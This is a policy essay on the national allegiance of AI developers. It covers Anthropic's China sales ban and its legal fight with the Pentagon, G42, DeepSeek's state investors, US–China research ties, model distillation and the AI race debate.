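An act that costs a developer money is better evidence of its allegiance than a patriotic speech. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers prefer American interests and the other 70 care only about profit. All 30 loyal developers make patriotic speeches, and so do 60 of the others. A developer that makes such a speech then has a 33% chance (30 in 90) of being loyal, hardly more than the initial 30%. But suppose that 20 of the loyal developers, and only five of the others, would turn away customers who supply 5% of their revenue. A developer that does this has an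 80% chance (20 in 25) of being loyal.

The cost of choosing a side has to be measured net of any reward. A developer that drops Chinese customers to win a larger Pentagon contract is making an ordinary business decision.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic did not offer its models in China, but Chinese companies were using them through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic announced a ban on organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where its products are not permitted, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

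A Singaporean start-up cannot buy access to Claude if a Beijing company owns 60% of it. If the owner is instead a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore, the numerical rule does not apply, because it counts only the holdings of companies. The broader wording about control might still cover the start-up. The US Treasury's rules on outbound investment are stricter on this point because they also count the shares of Chinese citizens.

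Anthropic's stated reason was that government orders may force Chinese-controlled customers to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the people who work there would prefer. A French bank could use the same argument against Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models in June 2026 on orders from the American government.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the *Financial Times* the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. A loss of $300 million would be about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The real loss may have been smaller, because some Chinese companies reportedly evaded the ban. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance, and lists overseas subsidiaries and cloud services among the methods.

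The ban also had commercial advantages. Anthropic said that Chinese companies could use its models' outputs to improve their own models and compete with American companies, so the ban partly protected it from imitators. It probably gained some goodwill in Washington too. But few companies give up that much revenue when no law requires it, so the ban is better evidence of allegiance than a speech would be.

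The object of this allegiance is less clear. Anthropic described the ban as a defence against "authoritarian" states, but in the same week it announced a funding round in which Qatar's state fund was a significant investor. Anthropic could answer that a minority shareholder cannot control it. Still, the ban follows American policy towards China more closely than it follows a general rule about dictatorships.

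### "Democratic AI" at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also says that it is on the side of democracies. In May 2025 it started a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which it said would help other countries build on "democratic AI". The first project was Stargate UAE, in the United Arab Emirates, which is a federation of hereditary monarchies rather than a democracy. The Emirates might otherwise have bought Chinese technology, which is a good argument that the project served American interests but does not make it democratic.

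Google made a similar statement in February 2025, when Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote on its blog that "democracies should lead in AI development". At the same time, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its 2026 contract with the Pentagon allows any lawful use of Gemini, which is consistent with both the statement and the decision to drop the pledge.

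OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February 2026, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff in a memo that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked.

OpenAI and Google thus acted roughly as their statements suggested they would, but the deals brought them customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Not all of their employees agreed. The court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic, signed by employees of both companies in a personal capacity.

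### G42 changes partners

G42, the Emirati AI group, used to have close business ties with both the United States and China. In 2024 it sold its Chinese stakes under American pressure. The sale is weak evidence of allegiance because G42 got a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and access to Nvidia's chips in return.

G42 received a further reward on 10 July 2026, when the US government loosened its export controls on the Emirates. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer needed licences for AI chips. In the official notice, the government praised the Emirates' help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion. These are reasons to trust the state, and G42 benefited because it belongs to the state's circle of approved companies. The November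 rule on advanced chips may have reversed some of this benefit.

The July decision came with the condition that G42 "become American" within nine months, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an Italian newspaper analysis. That would give it until about April 2027.

Critics fear that G42 will rent its new computing power to Chinese companies. Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the US decision to raise the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The November rule partly addresses the critics' fear because it covers renting as well as buying.

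G42 still talks like an Emirati company. In October its chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the Emirates, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. If G42 meets the American condition but keeps its Emirati owners and this ambition, it will count as American when it buys chips but remain Emirati for most other purposes. Its choice so far looks like a preference for American suppliers, which could change if China made better chips and sold them freely.

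### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and paid for it himself for years. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* reported that a state fund for the chip industry would lead the company's first outside funding round. It described DeepSeek as moving from "self-funded outlier to state-backed national champion".

That description was premature. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang led the round himself and kept control. State investors supplied only 2% of the money. They supplied 27% of the second round, in which DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) by the end of October. These figures come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom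 and the insurer China Life.

China's national AI fund had a small part in both rounds, with 1 billion yuan in each. State investors supplied about 19% of the two rounds together. If the first round raised *x* billion yuan, then

0.02*x* + 0.27 × 105.5 = 0.19 × (*x* + 105.5),

which gives *x* ≈ 50. The fund's first billion was therefore roughly all the state money in that round, but its second was less than 1% of the October total. The private company Tencent put in ten times as much each time.

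The US Treasury's investment rules meant that DeepSeek had to look for investors mainly at home, so taking this money does not show that it prefers the Chinese state's interests. China Life may simply want a good return. But state shareholders could gain the kind of soft power that Amodei feared from Gulf investors.

State investment in AI developers extends beyond DeepSeek and beyond China. Cheng's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reports that public funds in Beijing and Shanghai have invested in Moonshot AI. The Trump administration has reportedly discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other developers, according to The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty*.

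DeepSeek's work with Huawei is also hard to interpret. An anonymous blog, anintent, reports that China's largest internet companies ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips after DeepSeek released its V4 model. If so, DeepSeek has helped to create a market for Chinese chips, which Beijing badly wants. But DeepSeek has trouble getting Nvidia's best chips, so it would work with Huawei even if it had no national loyalty. It evidently still wants Nvidia's high-end chips, since it doubled its fundraising target partway through the October round, partly because they kept getting more expensive.

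Liang's own statements are more about technology than the state. He repeatedly told investors in May that his aim was artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 暗涌, he said China could not remain a follower in AI forever and should contribute more to the technology. Many patriotic engineers would agree, including those who don't want to help the government. Founders in China also risk more than American founders if they publicly disagree with their government, so Liang's silence on such matters is weak evidence of what he thinks.

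### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's allegiance faced a harder test in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude and the company did not want to agree. American defence and intelligence agencies already used Claude widely. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

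On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He began by saying that he believed in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies, and that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He then explained the two exceptions. He wrote that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. On surveillance, he wrote that the government could already buy records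 of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of "betrayal" and wrote that the military would move to "a better and more patriotic service". The formal designation followed in early March.

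#### The two cases

The Pentagon's main argument was that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards and weights. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of essential technology creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument that decisions about weapons should rest with a president, whom voters can remove,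 rather than with Amodei, over whom they have no say.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see users' questions, change the model or switch it off. It had never tried to stop an operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review, while the same two restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

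Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Law | Who must pose the risk | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | Federal trial court in California | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function | Federal appeals court in Washington | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

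The California judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about secret access to installed models and relied instead on a lack of "trust". It adds that officials kept discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The judge wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

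The appeals court in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. On the point about installed models, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deceptive acts. She did not think Congress had meant it for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

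On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In late November the request was still pending, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

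#### Was Anthropic disloyal?

The appeals court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A loyal company can therefore still be a supply-chain risk under that law.

Hegseth and Amodei seem to have meant different things by allegiance. For Hegseth, a patriotic company lets the elected government decide how to use its products within the law. Amodei claimed to be serving the country's interests and values as he understood them. A week later, he wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. Hegseth's view leaves a company no way to refuse a lawful government request and still be loyal to the country, while Amodei's lets a company call almost anything it prefers the national interest.

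The costs at least show that Anthropic meant what it said. It risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and told the appeals court that the designation might lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The refusal may have helped it recruit researchers who dislike military work, but it could not have counted on that to cover such losses. Anthropic has therefore accepted financial costs both to support American policy against China and to resist the American government. A foreign customer can conclude that Anthropic will favour the United States over China, but not that it will do whatever Washington asks when the law lets it refuse.

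### Bremmer's three types of company

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, sorted such companies into three types in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the largest technology companies had begun to rival states in geopolitical influence. *The next great game*, from Bremmer's company GZERO Media, summarises the types. Globalists try to reach customers and influence politics everywhere. Nationalists, or national champions, align themselves with a particular government and its goals. Techno-utopians expect technology and the course of history to leave governments behind.

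MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, is fairly close to a globalist company, as ByteDance was before the TikTok settlement. A sceptical blog post, *This year puts Bremmer on Tech companies and geopolitics* (2022), objected that the war in Ukraine and China's control of its technology companies showed how easily states can subdue such firms. The cases of TikTok and Manus support that objection.

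The other companies fit these categories less neatly. G42 is a national champion, but it serves Emirati goals by aligning itself with Washington. DeepSeek has the kind of investors a national champion has, but Liang's talk of general intelligence sounds closer to techno-utopianism. None of these companies acts as though governments will soon be irrelevant, since they all need chips, electricity or permission from a government.

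Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. It bans Chinese-owned customers, as a national champion would, but it rejected Pentagon terms that a national champion would have accepted. Bremmer does not distinguish between a country and its government in his second type, so that type does not cover a company that takes its country's side and then fights its government in court.

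## Do cross-border ties weaken the picture of two national teams?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with the view that AI developers compete on behalf of their states. People who hold this view seldom set it out as an argument, but it seems to depend on four premises.

| Premise | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Each developer belongs to one country | Leading developers that different tests place in different countries |
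| Benefit | A developer's gains are its country's gains | Profits, jobs or useful products that go largely to foreigners |
| Direction | That country's government can direct the developer | Companies that refuse their government and carry on, or foreign governments with more power over them |
| Separation | Ties between the two sides are too thin to give them shared stakes | Investment, research or trade that both sides would lose heavily by ending |

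If all four are true, a breakthrough at OpenAI benefits Americans, the US government can use it, and hardly anyone in China has a reason to welcome it.

### Ties among allies

Much of the foreign capital in American developers comes from friendly countries, such as Japan and the Gulf states. This investment counts against the benefit premise, because some of OpenAI's profits will go to Japan, but not against separation, because it gives nobody in Beijing a reason to hope that OpenAI does well. A defender of the two-team picture can say that each team is a group of allied countries rather than a single nation.

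But some of America's allies are preparing in case it stops sharing its models. Chavez thought in 2024 that governments with their own AI projects were challenging "the binary nature of U.S.-China competition". He cited Australia's national science agency, which warned that foreign models might become too costly or inaccessible, or change abruptly. The American order of June 2026 cut off French and Canadian users along with everyone else.

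In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model to test before release. Some people in the British government feared that American companies were following Washington's protectionism. Chen and Li (2026) repeat the story in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in quarrels between America and its allies.

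Researchers in allied countries also work with both sides. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) traces collaboration and exchanges of knowledge between countries from 2000 to 2021. Japan, Canada, Italy, Australia, France and Spain all grew closer to both the United States and China. Japan's links grew faster with China than with the United States, while France's grew faster with the United States.

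### Investment, papers and people

Ties between the United States and China themselves are a more direct test of separation.

The direction of investment is clearer than the amounts. American rules now restrict new investment in Chinese AI developers but leave existing holdings in place. If American funds own 10% of a Chinese developer worth $20 billion, their stake is worth $2 billion. If the company's value triples, their stake grows to $6 billion without any new investment. ByteDance is the most important real example of a Chinese developer with existing American investors.

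American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

AI research ties between the United States and China have weakened. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that this collaboration peaked in 2019. She sees research networks forming two clusters, one around each country. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between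 the two countries.

A falling share of joint papers need not mean less cooperation. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), a study of 496,577 papers published between 1990 and 2021, found that American papers increasingly had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped since 2017. Both can happen if the number of Chinese papers grows quickly. Suppose each country publishes 10,000 papers a year and they write 1,000 of them together, so the joint share is 10% for both. A few years later they write 1,200 together, but China now publishes 20,000 papers and the United States still publishes 10,000. The joint share has then risen to 12% for the United States but fallen to 6% for China.

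*The Securitization of Science* (2026) argues that growth at home explains much of the decline in China's international co-authorship. Between 2018 and 2022, the internationally co-authored share of Chinese papers fell in all 20 fields studied, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If official worries about sensitive technology were the main cause, the share should have fallen further in engineering than in psychology. This is a good argument against blaming field-specific rules, but visa trouble, the pandemic and fear of investigation could have discouraged scientists in every field from collaborating abroad.

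The number of joint AI papers would be more informative than their share. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* cites Stanford's annual index, which shows that the number still grew in 2021, but by only 2.1%, the slowest rate since 2010.

Researchers' movements have changed mostly among newcomers. Most of the established Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed with American institutions. The ten who went to Chinese ones were unusually influential: two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors. The American share of sampled authors at the NeurIPS conference fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11% to 28%. These shares are based on where people worked, so they also reflect researchers who never left China.

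Recruitment now runs in the other direction too. KrASIA reported that ByteDance was a leading sponsor of the 2025 conference and had recruiters there who spoke English and Chinese. It could offer jobs in either country.

Old investments and careers still connect the two countries, but new connections are becoming harder to make. Not every connection gives the two sides a shared stake. An American fund that owns ByteDance shares loses money if ByteDance fails, but a researcher who moved from Beijing to Seattle fifteen years ago gives the Chinese government no comparable reason to want Microsoft to succeed.

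### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer short of chips can pay for an answer from an American model once and use it many times. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, finds that the technique has spread beyond such experiments into ordinary industrial use.

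Distillation is legal and common, but it can breach a contract. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts such use without its permission. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. The White House made a similar accusation in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

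In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but said it was the core of these companies' strategy rather than just a supplement.

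Some of the detail is doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

The volume of answers does not show whether distillation was the core of anyone's strategy. GPT-4's training data was about 13 trillion tokens, according to Chavez. Ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would be less than 0.1% of that. But a few well-chosen answers to hard problems can be far more useful than the same amount of ordinary web text, which is why the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were worth using. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

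China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li report. In private talks in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

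Beijing made a counter-accusation that month, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The two practices differ somewhat because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such use.

If the American accusation is right and distillation is at the core of Chinese AI development, Moonshot benefits whenever Anthropic improves Claude, so the two national teams are not separate. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a different conclusion. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", he said, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his warning, reported the same day, that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

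Still, ties like this mainly benefit one side. Moonshot has a stake in Anthropic's progress because it copies Anthropic's work, but Anthropic gains little from the copying and may lose customers, which gives it a reason to end the tie.

### Ties as a means of pressure

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized interdependence* why economic ties may not calm rivalry, even though each side has something to lose. International networks tend to concentrate power at a few central points. A state with authority over one of these points can collect information about everyone who passes through it, or it can shut an opponent out. They call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

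Their main examples include SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used information from SWIFT to identify organisations that funded terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, as a review on Lawfare recounts. Iran's banks had joined the network to do business, and the United States and Europe used their dependence on it against Iran's government.

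The American chip-rental rule and the June 2026 order to Anthropic are both chokepoints. Distillation is closer to the panopticon. The three American agencies could list the skills that each Chinese company was trying to copy, presumably because American developers can see the requests that reach their models. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude to write and analyse its own software, so it may have shown a competitor some of its code. They also advise American developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a company that trains on a rival's answers can't be sure the rival hasn't spoiled them.

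China also has chokepoints, as Meta found when it had to give up Manus. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly even over Taiwan.

Using a chokepoint also gives the other side a reason to find a way round it. As Chinese companies shift spending from Nvidia to Chinese chips, the next American restriction becomes less effective and Nvidia has less of a stake in good relations with China. Governments that act as if the two countries' AI industries were already separate can therefore cause them to separate.

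Cross-border ties can still restrain rivalry, because companies that benefit from them lobby against restrictions. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia has argued for years against controls on its sales. So far, this lobbying has mostly slowed the government rather than stopped it. The government went ahead with the rental rule in November even though Nvidia and data centre companies stood to lose money.

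### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the AI race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he thinks China is not trying to win this one.

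He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in an essay for The Wire China. Most influential policy advisers in China doubted that artificial general intelligence was close, and the country's leaders had not made it a national target. The leaders wanted companies to adopt AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that American companies, meanwhile, were racing one another and using the threat of China to argue against regulation.

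Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples of how companies have used the story of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. The article also notes that the Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state effort would require.

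The narrative could be true even if American companies profit from it, and its best defence does not require showing that China has already decided to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that China can still compete. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes him as saying that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If he is right about the advantage, relying on a rival's present plans would be reckless, because a government can change its plans in a month, faster than a competitor can build data centres.

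China's plans may already be changing. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, which is cautious but more than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found a year earlier. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that companies and superpowers are running two "barely controlled" races at the same time (Ferguson 2026). If he is right, fierce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is not evidence against a contest between the US and Chinese governments.

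*Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else, and if it couldn't, the case for haste is much weaker. Racing as a precaution is also a problem because Beijing can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the story of a race takes hold, China may feel compelled to join even if it would rather not.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is compatible with all four premises of the two-team argument. Chinese developers could be thoroughly Chinese and obey their government, while that government mainly wanted better factories. There would then be two teams with different goals.

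### Do national labels make companies national?

Governments screen, restrict and claim AI companies on the basis of nationality, and in doing so may be tying them more closely to one country. DeepSeek took Chinese state money and worked with Huawei after American rules limited its access to American investors and Nvidia's best chips. Manus went from an office in Singapore and an American owner to Chinese shareholders and jobs in Beijing.

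The opposite view is that governments only recognise dependence that already exists. China could recover Manus because two of its founders were in China, and Washington could stop Anthropic because its managers and suppliers were within reach. A national label achieves little without that dependence. Mistral, for example, still needs American chips even if French politicians call it sovereign.

DeepSeek's case is inconclusive because the company would have needed outside money as it grew, and much of that money in China belongs to the state. A dispute over NeurIPS is a better test because so little else changed.

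On 23 March 2026 the organisers, a foundation in San Diego, published rules that appeared to exclude every institution under American sanctions, including Huawei and SenseTime. They reversed the decision four days later, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology, which had withdrawn travel funding, still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit work because they feared seeming "politically incorrect".

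Nobody's citizenship, employer or source of chips had changed in those four days, and American officials had not asked for the ban. Yet the mistake gave Chinese scientists a reason to publish at home and Chinese conferences a reason to compete for their work. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays that makes the general point that the race framing is dangerous less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

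Labels seem to work best when people depend on whoever applies them and a rule or threat accompanies them. Chinese scientists depended on their national association for money and promotion, so its disapproval mattered. If an association in Brussels urged European developers to avoid Nvidia, it would probably have little effect.

### How the premises hold up

*Assignment* is nearly true of the companies that matter most to the two-team picture. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot each have their headquarters, leaders and most important research in one country. *Assignment* is less true of ByteDance, which has foreign owners and trains models abroad, and it was doubtful for Google DeepMind while Gemini was controlled from London. Mistral and G42 belong to neither the United States nor China, and putting them on a team means treating their dependence on American technology as more important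 than their own governments.

*Benefit* is the weakest premise if it means money. OpenAI's profits will go partly to investors in Japan and the Gulf, ByteDance's success makes some Americans richer, and Airbnb saves money by using a Chinese model. The premise is stronger if it means military power. If a model finds flaws in an enemy's software, the government that controls access to the model gains an advantage that foreign shareholders do not. People who argue about whether a company's success is good for its country often mean different kinds of success.

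How far a government can *direct* its companies depends on what it wants. Washington stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners within hours, but could not make it accept the Pentagon's terms. Beijing undid the sale of Manus, but the evidence that it directs Chinese developers' daily work is weaker. The American agencies allege only that Beijing was probably aware of distillation, and the government documents that Reuters examined encourage the technique but contain no instruction to copy American models. Governments can stop their companies from doing things much more easily than they can choose what the companies build, and the picture of two national teams requires both powers.

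*Separation* was plainly false ten years ago but is becoming more accurate. New investment faces legal barriers, fewer Chinese researchers seem to be coming to America, and scientists on both sides are nervous about working together. But the models are more closely connected than the companies. Airbnb benefits when Alibaba improves Qwen and, if the American agencies are right, Alibaba benefits from Anthropic's improvements to Claude.
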